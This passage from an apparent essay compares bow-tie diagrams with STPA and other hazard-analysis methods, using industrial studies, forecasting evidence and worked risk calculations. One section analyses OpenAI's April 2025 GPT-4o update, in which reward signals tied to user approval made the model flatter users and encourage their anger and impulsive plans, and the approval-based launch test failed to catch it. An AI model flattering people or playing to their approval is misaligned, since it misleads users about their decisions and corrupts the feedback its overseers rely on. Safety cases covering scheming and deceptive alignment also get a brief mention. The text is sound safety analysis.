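Low scores for systems methods would matter less if analysts using the older methods disagreed just as much. The best evidence on this comes from a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a British regulator analysed the same ammonia storage plant. All had the same documents and could visit the site. They described accident scenarios in very different levels of detail, but every team identified the most important ones.

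The teams disagreed far more about frequencies. One team estimated that a truck would come loose from the arm that unloads it once in 270 years, and another estimated once in 6.7 million years. Both teams used fault trees or event trees. The team with the higher frequency included causes such as excessive movement of the arm, and these dominated its estimate. For the rupture of one pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Some teams considered 10 metres of the pipe and others 900, and one assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Correct fault-tree logic and arithmetic could not have resolved these differences, because the teams made different assumptions about the plant.

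Giving a range instead of a single figure, as Touzet and colleagues suggest for AI, may not capture this disagreement. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise in which individual teams gave ranges much narrower than the spread of estimates between teams, so each team had underestimated how far another competent team might disagree with it.

The six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on the order of the risks. Four ranked a ship coming loose from its unloading arm first, and all six put the sudden rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. Their figures were therefore more useful for deciding what to repair first than for deciding whether the plant was safe enough.

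The seventh team counted independent barriers instead. It treated an accident as likely if one or two failures could cause it, and as very unlikely if more than three had to coincide. It therefore ranked the truck tank's rupture among the most likely accidents and the ship's disconnection among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the number of barriers is not enough to describe a risk unless analysts also judge how good the barriers are. Anyone who reads a bow-tie by counting the barriers on each line could make the same mistake, since one strong tank wall may protect better than three unreliable alarms.

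In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) asked two hospital teams to use FMEA to predict what could go wrong when staff gave patients either of two antibiotics. They compared the predictions with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports and the same kind as in Leveson's hospital example. Analysts using STPA have to consider what happens when someone fails to give a command, and those using HAZOP have to consider "no flow", so either method might have prompted the teams to think of a missed dose. Shebl and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that staff report only a small proportion of incidents, so the 22 may not be typical.

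FMEA users commonly rank failures by scoring severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three scores. Shebl and colleagues object that these scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. People also disagree about the scores themselves. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 possible failures. For half of them, the scores for severity, probability or detection differed by more than five points. The staff settled the final scores at a meeting, but this did not show that the scores were correct.

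None of these studies had several teams draw a bow-tie of the same system and measured how far they agreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2018) organised an exercise for volunteers in which one team applied a bow-tie and AcciMap to the explosions at Tianjin in China, while another applied CAST and AcciMap to the accident at Moerdijk. Because both the teams and the accidents differed, nobody could tell how much of any difference came from the method. A demanding test has been done on the fault trees and event trees that make up a bow-tie, but not on how users choose a top event and decide what counts as a barrier.

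It would therefore be unfair to reject STPA because its users disagree. The studies also do not show that users of all the methods disagree equally, because the researchers measured different things, and a score from one study cannot be converted into a score from another. The ammonia teams differed in their estimates of frequency, the Sewol analysts in the causes they listed, and the Uber participants in how they sorted causes they had been given.

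### Accident rates and AI

None of these studies measured whether either approach lowers the accident rate. Serious accidents are too rare for a small trial to settle the question. Suppose a plant has one every 100 years on average, and a better method would halve that rate. If researchers followed 100 plants using each method for ten years, they would expect ten accidents in one group and five in the other. Even if the methods were equally good, chance would split 15 accidents at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. Counting minor incidents would give larger numbers, but a method that encouraged people to report more of them would then make a plant appear less safe.

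None of the studies tested the methods on a frontier AI system either. The Uber car used AI, but the participants sorted known causes of a crash. The studies of AI agents by Carlucci and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues each used only one of the two approaches. Differences in how people analyse a train door may not apply to an AI agent whose behaviour changes with the wording of a request.

An AI company could start by giving several teams a description of an agent as it was before a past incident, asking some to draw a bow-tie and others to use STPA, and seeing which teams identified the cause. The company should choose agents that nobody had previously analysed with either method. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with the fertilizer study, in which an earlier HAZOP may already have led to fixes for the flaws that method is best at finding.

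## When does a simple model serve better than an accurate one?

A method that finds more hazards also gives people more to read, check and argue about, so the fullest analysis may not be the most useful. Researchers who study existential risk argued about this in November 2022, after Gideon Futerman published the script of a talk, *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*. The talk contrasts two ways of studying catastrophes (Futerman, 2022). In the simple approach, researchers list the most important hazards, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and study each more or less separately. In the complex approach, they also study vulnerability, exposure and response. If a peanut kills someone who is allergic to it, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and the exposure is being in the same room as the peanut.

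Futerman objects that separate hazards can be impossible to tell apart in practice. Suppose a deadly pandemic spreads through world trade, governments cut transport to slow it, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famine. Anyone keeping separate totals for pandemics and climate change would have to decide which one caused the resulting collapse, although neither would have caused it alone. Futerman still wants people to use simple models, and compares them to Newtonian physics, which is incomplete but much easier to make progress with.

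The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* estimates several existential risks, replied that both approaches have their place. He starts with the simplest possible model and adds complexity only when it is clearly needed to correct a glaring fault. Every model is simpler than the world, so Ord asks whether extra accuracy is worth the loss of clarity and the greater risk of overfitting (mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns). Simple models can also produce insights that other people can check. Ord thought that a complex model more often improves its user's intuitions, which nobody else can check without spending about as long with the model. He was happy to wait for supporters of complex models to point to important results.

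Haydn Belfield gave an example of what a simple model might miss. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson had studied how well island nations would cope with a range of disasters. New Zealand produces plenty of food but moves it by road, and it had closed its only oil refinery. Belfield suggested that having a refinery might make the country more resilient, and doubted that people using a simple model would necessarily have thought of this.

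Bow-ties might also have revealed the fuel shortage. If an analyst had drawn one for each disaster and asked how food would reach people afterwards, the shortage would have appeared on the right of several diagrams. But an analyst studying a volcano or a pandemic has no particular reason to ask that question, whereas a study of the food supply starts with it. The refinery suggestion still needs checking, since a refinery needs crude oil, and a disaster that stopped petrol imports might also stop crude imports. Even so, this is the kind of insight Ord wanted. It takes two sentences to explain, and an official could check it without repeating Boyd and Wilson's work.

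In the same discussion, Futerman was more sceptical of using simple models to show that something is not a major risk. This distinction makes sense, since one plausible chain of events is enough to show that a danger exists, but failing to find one shows much less because the model may omit the route that matters.

### What a model can leave out

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins imagined a model that left nothing out about several species interacting and evolving in a changing environment. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Computers at the time could not solve the equations, and even if they could, the solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a reader. Computers have improved enormously since then, but the measurements would still be needed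 and the solution would be no easier to understand.

Levins argued that scientists cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Some fishery biologists gave up generality to make precise predictions about particular species. A company does much the same when it puts measured failure rates on a bow-tie of its own database agent. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, and got exact results from general equations. Multiplying independent failure rates similarly gives an exact answer for any row of barriers but is realistic for few of them. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether one quantity would be larger than another. A STAMP diagram can represent a hospital or an AI company, but it also lacks precision because it contains no numbers.

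Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later objected that adding a term to a model can improve all three qualities. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) agreed that this can happen, especially with a poor model, which can improve in every respect. But he said that with a good model, a large gain in one quality usually means some loss in another. He argued that if extra terms always helped, no one would have a reason to stop adding them.

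Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. Suppose a model states, correctly, that plants need nutrients. Replacing "nutrients" with "zinc and magnesium" makes the model more detailed, but it also implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium are less important. The same can happen on a bow-tie. "The agent misunderstands a request" covers many cases, and if an engineer replaces it with two specific misunderstandings, colleagues may think somebody has considered the others and dismissed them.

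Whether an omission matters depends on the question. In Levins's example, early geneticists knew that environments change but assumed a constant one when they asked whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. Selection that varied in strength between 0.001 and 0.01 would have an effect between those of constant selection at the two values, so including the variation would only have complicated the answer.

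Other omissions can reverse a conclusion. A standard equation for population growth implied that species with a higher growth rate would have smaller average populations. Levins pointed out that adding a term for deaths from outside predators can change this. The population then settles at

K(1 − p/r),

where K is the number the environment can support, p is the death rate from predators and r is the growth rate. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. Levins therefore trusted a conclusion more when several models with different simplifications led to it, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The independence is essential. Five bow-ties that all omit the same shared cause will agree with one another and still be wrong.

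The statistician George Box is known for the phrase "all models are wrong but some are useful". *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) illustrates it with the law PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form reflects how gas molecules behave. Box advised scientists to start with a simple model, examine its errors, and add only what those errors show to be missing.

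Box wrote that simplicity illuminates "when important aspects of the truth are simple", which they may not be. He also wanted scientists to include some complications from the start, such as correlation between successive measurements, if experience showed that these were common and could have major consequences. Shared causes of failure are just as familiar to safety engineers, so a company has little excuse for leaving them out of its model until an accident happens.

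### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians can state Ord's concern about overfitting exactly. When people use a model to predict a number, the average squared error is

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the predictions would be from the truth on average if people built the model many times from fresh data. Variance is how much those predictions would differ from one another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no model could predict. A more detailed model usually has less bias but more variance, because people have to estimate more quantities from the same data.

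Suppose the company with the database agent wants to predict how often its approvers will miss risky commands in an unfamiliar programming language. The true miss rate is 25%, compared with 20% for commands in general. The company has tested its approvers on 400 commands, only 20 of them in that language. It can use the overall rate, which is 5 percentage points too low on average, or the rate from the 20 relevant tests, which is right on average but varies widely by chance. The variance of a rate p measured in n tests is p(1 − p)/n, so for the 20 tests it is 0.25 × 0.75 / 20 = 0.0094, or 94 squared percentage points. The table gives the expected errors of both predictions on the next 100 commands in the language.

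| Squared percentage points | Overall rate, 400 tests | Separate rate, 20 tests | Separate rate, 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 4 | 94 | 9 |
| Noise | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 48 | 113 | 28 |

With 20 relevant tests, the cruder model is much better, even though the company knows it is wrong. The separate rate becomes better after about 65 tests.

### Evidence from forecasting

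The psychologist Robyn Dawes provided the best-known evidence for simple rules in a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear rule, in the mathematical sense, multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes reviewed tasks such as predicting students' grades and diagnosing psychiatric patients, and found that rules with equal weights generally did better than expert judgement. Experts were still needed to choose the factors and to know whether each should raise or lower the score, but they were much worse at combining the factors in their heads.

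Wharton Magazine reports a similar result for presidential elections. Giving equal weights to the variables in existing forecasting models reduced their error by 5% on average. A single equal-weights model with all 27 variables from nine models had 48% less error than the typical model. This model is simple only in its weights, since it uses more variables than a typical forecaster does. Evidence for simple weights therefore doesn't count against systems theorists' advice that engineers look widely for causes.

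Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods. They called a method simple if decision-makers could easily understand how it worked and how the forecasts related to their decisions. The balance of evidence did not show that complexity improved accuracy in any of the papers. In the 25 papers with quantitative comparisons, complex methods increased error by 27% on average. Gilliland (2016) recounts in *Changing the paradigm for business forecasting (Part 4 of 12)* that Green and Armstrong had expected only a modest advantage for simple methods. They had also spent more than two years asking for papers with experimental evidence that complexity helps under some conditions, and had found none.

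The 27% is an average over very different tasks, and what counts as simple depends on the audience, because a method that an engineer understands easily may confuse a company's board. Complex methods have also done better since then where data are plentiful. The winners of the 2020 M5 competition, which involved forecasting Walmart's sales, used machine learning on tens of thousands of sales series. The argument continues in finance, where Daniel Buncic has challenged earlier research in which investment portfolios performed better as the prediction models became more complex, according to CXO Advisory's *Complexity, or Simplicity?*. Neither simple nor complex models always win because, in the formula for error, more data reduces variance but not the bias of a model that is too simple.

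All this evidence comes from predictions that people could make repeatedly and compare with what happened. There is no record of catastrophes caused by powerful AI, so nobody can compare the accuracy of simple and complex models of them. The lack of data is a reason to keep models small, because most of the extra quantities in a complex model would be guesses. But it also makes a small model's bias harder to discover, because Box's method depends on having errors to examine, and a model of catastrophe may produce none until a catastrophe happens.

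A model with a good record on ordinary cases may still fail in the most important ones. A commenter on a forum post about simple models described an analyst's energy projections, which left out any technology too new to have hard data. Such projections could look accurate for years and still fail this way. A company's database agent, if tested only on careless requests, could likewise fail against its first determined attacker.

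### Would a better model change the first repair?

A company can't measure the accuracy of a model of rare disasters, so it needs another way to judge what the model leaves out. One test is whether adding the omitted details would change the company's decision. If the company is choosing what to repair first, leaving them out is harmless as long as the same repair would still rank first.

Suppose the database company can afford one of two projects, which cost the same. It can halve its approvers' misses, from 20% of risky requests to 10%, or it can correct the inventory that labels each database as live or archived. The company's bow-tie treats the two barriers as independent and shows wrong labels only as a weakness of the permission check. At present, the estimated probability that both barriers fail is

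0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Halving the approvers' misses would reduce the estimate from 0.02 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a cut of 50%. Correcting the labels would lower the check's miss rate to 0.0526 and the estimate to 0.0526 × 0.2 = 0.0105, a cut of 47%. The company would therefore choose to improve the approvers, though the difference is small.

The bow-tie omits the fact that the approvers rely on the same inventory. With this shared cause, which affects 5% of risky requests, the probability of joint failure is 0.0579, as in the earlier calculation. If the company halves the approvers' misses, wrong labels still cause 5 of the remaining 10 percentage points. The approvers' miss rate on correctly labelled requests falls to 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526, so

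P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 = 0.0526.

If the company corrects the labels instead, only the separate failures remain:

P(both fail) = 0.0526 × 0.1579 = 0.0083.

| Project | Cut in risk on the simple bow-tie | Cut in risk with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the approvers' misses | 50% | 9% |
| Correct the labels | 47% | 86% |

The simplification fails the test. With 25 risky requests a year, the agent currently deletes live data about 1.45 times a year. The project the bow-tie ranks first would reduce this to 1.32, while the other would reduce it to 0.21.

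The independence assumption is only partly to blame. Suppose the bow-tie had shown wrong labels as a weakness of both barriers, but the company had still multiplied the two miss rates. Correcting the labels would then have cut the estimate by 58%, from 0.02 to 0.0083, and the company would have chosen the right project. It would still have believed that the agent deletes live data once every two years, when it actually does so nearly three times. A model can therefore be badly wrong about the size of a risk and still be good enough for choosing repairs, though not for deciding whether to use the agent at all, which depends on that size.

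People can often apply the test without building the complete model they wanted to avoid. The company can keep the measured miss rates at 10% and 20%, and work out how common wrong labels would have to be before correcting them became the better project. The threshold is slightly under 1% of risky requests, so a rough estimate of how common wrong labels are will do. If requests are spread evenly across the databases, a check of 200 labels would find about ten errors at a rate of 5% and about two at a rate of 1%. But the test doesn't help with an omission that nobody suspects, such as the chemical reaction that everyone at Moerdijk believed was impossible.

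The same test applies to estimates of existential risk. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises. An essay written for a contest on AI risk adapted a similar calculation to account for which would come first, an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a complete solution to alignment. It ran thousands of simulations using dates and probabilities from a 2022 survey of people in the AI risk community. Accounting for the order of events reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

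A funder deciding whether AI safety deserves any money might act the same way on either figure. The order of events matters much more to someone deciding whether to delay AI. Suppose that once powerful AI exists, each year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 4% chance of solving alignment for good. Catastrophe then comes first about 20% of the time. If developers wait ten years while alignment research continues at the same pace, the research has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34% chance of succeeding before they build powerful AI, and the risk falls from 20% to 13%. A model that multiplies six fixed probabilities shows no effect from the delay unless somebody remembers to change the estimates.

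### What completeness costs

An unranked list gives a company little help in deciding what to do first. The HAZOP team at the fertilizer plant produced 436 actions, and Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps in companies' published plans with STECA alone, one of their three methods. They left the ranking to people inside AI companies, who have the incident histories and workload data it would require. They also warned that figures based on public documents would look better founded than they were.

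Their caution is reasonable, but a company can't treat 50 findings as equally urgent. Suppose it has 100 working days for repairs and each repair takes 20 days. It can finish five repairs, but if it spends two days on every finding, it will finish none. Suppose too that five of the findings contribute 16% of the total risk each, the other 45 share the remaining 20%, and the contributions add up. Repairing the right five would remove 80% of the risk, while repairing five at random would remove 10% on average. Even if a poor ranking identified only three of the right five, the five repairs would remove about 49%.

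Long analyses are also hard to check. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 250 loss scenarios would need a full working week to read them all, and longer to notice that one was missing. Carlucci and colleagues kept their models coarse partly because a diagram with every component of monitoring, code review, access control and incident response would have been too dense. Users of systems methods therefore simplify too, and should ask whether what they leave out would change which repair comes first.

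Analysts can shorten the work by analysing fewer hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* explains that they can use STPA to work towards full coverage or to examine selected hazards. AI companies' safety frameworks already concentrate on a few threats that could do extreme damage. If a company has identified hazards of particular concern, the paper recommends concentrating on preventing those.

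This saves effort, but the results depend on who selected the hazards. At Moerdijk, Shell had rated the unit that exploded as low-risk, so its procedure did not call for a bow-tie. A company that used STPA only on its highest-rated hazards could make the same mistake.

The problem of priorities also came up in the debate about existential risk. John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change, told Futerman that the same reasoning would make many other problems count as cascading risks, including antimicrobial resistance, housing regulation and bad monetary policy. Halstead argued that if each added between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to existential risk, catastrophe would be almost certain. That doesn't follow from the examples, since twelve independent problems would produce a total risk of about 11% at 1% each, and about 0.1% at 0.01% each. But Halstead had found a real difficulty,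 because Futerman agreed that all these problems could contribute to systemic risk, which gives a funder no way to choose among them.

### When a ranking is worse than none

Systems theorists can reply that a ranking from a model with the wrong structure is worse than no ranking. The database company, for example, would cut the risk by 9% if it followed its bow-tie. Choosing between the two projects by coin toss would cut the risk by 47% on average, because the other project would cut it by 86%. Similarly, the team that counted barriers at the ammonia plant ranked the accidents in nearly the reverse of the other teams' order.

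A wrong model does less damage when its errors are small and unrelated to which causes are most important. Its ranking of causes will then usually still be better than chance. The danger is greatest when the model consistently understates the most important causes. A bow-tie that omits shared causes can do this, because a cause that slightly weakens several barriers looks minor on each branch. Poor records, time pressure and budget cuts can all weaken barriers in this way. Omitting them is therefore more likely to distort a ranking than omitting a few threats that each affect one barrier.

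People may also give too much weight to hazards that are easy to explain. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that specific catastrophes get more attention than risks from complex interactions between failures because they are easier to understand and imagine. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* similarly warns that catastrophes may arise from combinations of processes that would not seem to deserve attention on their own. Hendrycks and Woodside had the same worry about researchers who expect every project to have a simple story of impact. Ord's preference for insights that others can check is a good way to catch mistakes, but how easily people can check a claim about a risk is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

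A company that refuses to rank its 50 findings will still repair some before others, and it may start with the cheapest or the most recent. The database company could have avoided its mistake by adding one term to its formula and checking 200 labels, but it would first have had to suspect the inventory, which was harder. An analyst using STPA would ask what information the permission check and the approvers each rely on, and would find that both rely on the inventory.

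## Can both approaches be used on the same AI system?

A company can draw both a bow-tie and a control structure of the same AI system. Outsiders can try both on a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI has published enough about what went wrong. The update, released in April 2025, made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the mistake.

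### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

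The combined model then did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are standard sets of test questions, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and no launch test measured it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had to decide whether its testers' doubts outweighed the good results, and it launched the model.

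The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, the second account blamed a combination of changes that together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) welcomed the second account after criticising the first as "relatively thin".

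### The update as a bow-tie

The hazard is a chatbot that can influence people's decisions. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. A sensible top event is a sycophantic model reaching ordinary users.

The bow-tie needs a single threat, an update that favours agreement, and a fault tree behind it can join the training changes with an AND gate. Drawing each change as a separate threat would join them with an OR gate, which means any one could be enough, but OpenAI thinks that the changes mattered in combination. Suppose the main reward signal pulls against flattery with a strength of 2, and each of three changes pulls towards it with a strength of 1. Any one change leaves the main signal in control, two produce a tie, and all three make the model flatter people.

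The preventive barriers were all incomplete. The offline evaluations could not detect sycophancy. The expert testers noticed something wrong, but their doubts could not stop a launch. The A/B test had a subtler weakness, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore pass the test because of that fault. This is a common-cause failure, and testing the model on more users would not have removed it.

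On the right side of the diagram, monitoring, the new prompt and the rollback did work. They took about four days from the full release, and the company spent roughly half of that time discovering the problem.

### The update as a control problem

An analyst using STPA would first ask who controlled what. Some staff set the reward signals, others reviewed the model, and somebody decided to launch it. In its accounts, OpenAI attributes the launch decision only to "we", so an outside analyst would have to record the decision-maker as unknown.

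These people expected the update to be fairly subtle, so they did not announce it. They had also paid little attention to how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

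The control structure also contains a loop, because the company used users' approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether it was ready. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, but the harm from flattery may appear weeks later, after the person has acted on the answer. If the company had kept using approval for both purposes, each update could have been more flattering than the last while its scores improved.

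The tests apparently worked as their designers intended, so this is a reasonable AI example of Leveson's argument that working components can produce a loss together. However, OpenAI did test the combined model, and its mistake was to use tests that could not detect the effects of the combination.

### Remedies and hindsight

| Remedy | Bow-tie | Control view | In OpenAI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
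| Test for sycophancy before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let bad behaviour or testers' doubts block a launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Try some updates on volunteers first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release gradually and prepare a faster rollback | Yes | Yes, as a late command | No |
| Judge launches by data that training does not reward | Only if someone checks for shared causes | Yes | Partly |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | No | Yes | Yes |
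| Check how combined changes alter the balance of rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Tell users about known limitations | No | Yes | Yes |

The most obvious repairs follow from both views. The bow-tie puts more emphasis on what happens after release, which OpenAI largely neglects in its plans. The A/B test had already been a small release, so a gradual release would have helped only if OpenAI had monitored something other than approval. The control view adds changes to training itself, which are not barriers.

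Both analyses benefit from hindsight. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so a team listing possible problems in March could have included it, but probably as one entry among dozens. The testers' doubts also look more convincing now than they did then. Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about every faulty update and a third of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

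0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/3) = 14%.

Six out of seven such warnings would be false. A warning would still justify a few more days of testing, but a company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose a third of its good updates. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about earlier updates.

The causes are also less certain than they appear in either diagram. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a test of whether the flattery disappears when the model is retrained without one of the changes.

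### Harms that a safety case can miss

Some AI companies have begun to justify releases with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers identify the hazards for these arguments. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. This excludes psychological harm from sycophancy, so OpenAI could have had a sound safety case of this kind and still released the April update.

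Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. It might be when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars, or only when the AI is superintelligent and scheming, and it is unclear who should decide. They also object that AI safety cases concentrate on release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case that covered GPT-4o's design in this way would have included the choice of reward signals as well as the launch tests.

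Their own example, an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, doesn't solve the problem of finding hazards. It covers two dangers that AI researchers already discuss, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere they suggest that a developer might knowingly accept more sycophancy as a side effect of training on human feedback. This would at least put the decision on record, but somebody would still have to estimate how much harm the sycophancy could do.

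*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that developers cannot be highly confident in a safety case unless they have looked for hazards systematically. That is plausible, but STPA starts from a list of losses, so a team that listed only catastrophes would miss sycophancy too.

### Bow-ties with connected barriers

Several researchers have tried to combine the two approaches in one model. In *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers*, Slater and Hill turn each barrier on a bow-tie into a FRAM function, with its own inputs, resources and preconditions. The model then links an alarm to the functions it depends on, such as maintenance and the operator's alertness. Engineers can see when two barriers depend on the same thing, which an ordinary bow-tie doesn't show.

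Slater and Hill also attach numbers and equations to the functions. In their simplest example, a kettle's power, the amount of water and the heating time determine the water's temperature, which helps determine the quality of the tea. An engineer can run a model like this many times with random starting values and see which variations defeat a barrier. Hill and Slater describe the technique in a separate paper, *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*.

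They apply the combined method to Buncefield, a British fuel depot where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005. The operator was supposed to watch the tank's level, supported by a series of alarms. If the operator ignored the early alarms and the last one failed, nothing would detect the overflow in time, unless the last alarm's sensor could stop the pump by itself. In their model of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the driller relies on other teams for cement, drilling mud, data and maintenance, but it is unclear how much control the driller has over their work.

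For GPT-4o, a diagram of this kind would show user ratings feeding into both training and the A/B test. But Slater and Hill acknowledge that the method is harder to use than a bow-tie, and they still recommend simple risk scores for managers. They say much less about feedback loops than about how barriers depend on one another. Their examples are accidents that investigators had already explained, so they do not test whether engineers would have found the same weaknesses beforehand.

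### Bow-ties as Bayesian networks

Engineers can also convert a bow-tie into a Bayesian network. As *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) explains, each node is a variable, and each arrow is a dependency with a table of conditional probabilities. The bow-tie's threats, barriers and consequences become nodes, and the tables replace its gates. An engineer can then add a shared cause as another node with arrows to every barrier it affects.

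The main gain is that staff can update the estimates when they get new evidence. In the database company, wrong labels affect 5% of risky requests and cause both the permission check and the approvers to miss them. The check misses 10% of risky requests, half of them because of wrong labels. If staff learn that the check has missed a command, the probability that the label was wrong therefore rises from 5% to 50%. If the approvers missed the command too, the probability rises to 0.05 / 0.058, or 86%, and staff should inspect the inventory first.

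The company can also update its failure rates over time. Suppose its original 5% came from 5 errors in 100 labels, and it later finds 20 errors in another 200. The combined estimate is 25 / 300, or 8.3%. If the inventory is getting worse, however, the old checks will make the estimate too low, so the company should give them less weight.

The tables are difficult to fill in. A barrier with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, unless engineers make simplifying assumptions. Modeling feedback also requires a separate copy of each variable for each period, as in the hot-spot example.

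### Systems analysis first, numbers second

A third option is to look for dangerous scenarios with a systems method, then rank them with a fault tree. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) describes HAZCADS, a method that combines STPA with fault trees. The Electric Power Research Institute and Sandia National Laboratories developed it for digital equipment. Engineers can find the fault tree's cut sets before they have any failure rates.

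In OpenAI's case, STPA might identify the danger of launching an update when no test can detect its main fault. A fault tree would then combine three events: training favours flattery, the tests miss it, and the testers' doubts do not block the launch. Preventing any one of these would stop the failure from happening this way, so OpenAI could choose the cheapest reliable fix and estimate probabilities only if the choice was close.

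This combination lets a company search broadly and still end up with a short list. It also requires two kinds of expertise, and some findings are hard to carry over from one approach to the other. For example, "Nobody owns the list of permitted commands" is a lasting condition with no failure rate, so an analyst has to turn it into an event, such as the list being out of date when a command arrives, and may lose part of the original finding. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach* adds that STPA needs a clear procedure to find common-cause failures in systems with many backups.

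The first stage need not take much staff time. Two Google engineers worked on STPA part-time for five months, which is a small effort for a large company. They found defects, and according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, knowing about them would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made with hindsight.

AI researchers have proposed a similar order of work without STPA. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Analysts then trace paths to harm and place them in broad bands of likelihood and severity. Murray and colleagues think this may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They prefer to choose a few representative ones first, which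 saves work but could miss an unfamiliar danger.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The same group, at SaferAI, has built some of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they estimate

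annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They divided each attack into steps from a standard list of 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that the attacker had to succeed at every included step. They first estimated the damage without AI, then asked how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, language models simulated the experts' answers. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of damage.

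Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI multiplies the four factors by 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.2, expected damage rises by a factor of 2.77. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the increase by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The number of attackers accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 2.77, or 40% of the increase, and the number of attempts for only 9%. A government might therefore put more effort into discouraging new attackers than into limiting how often each one tries.

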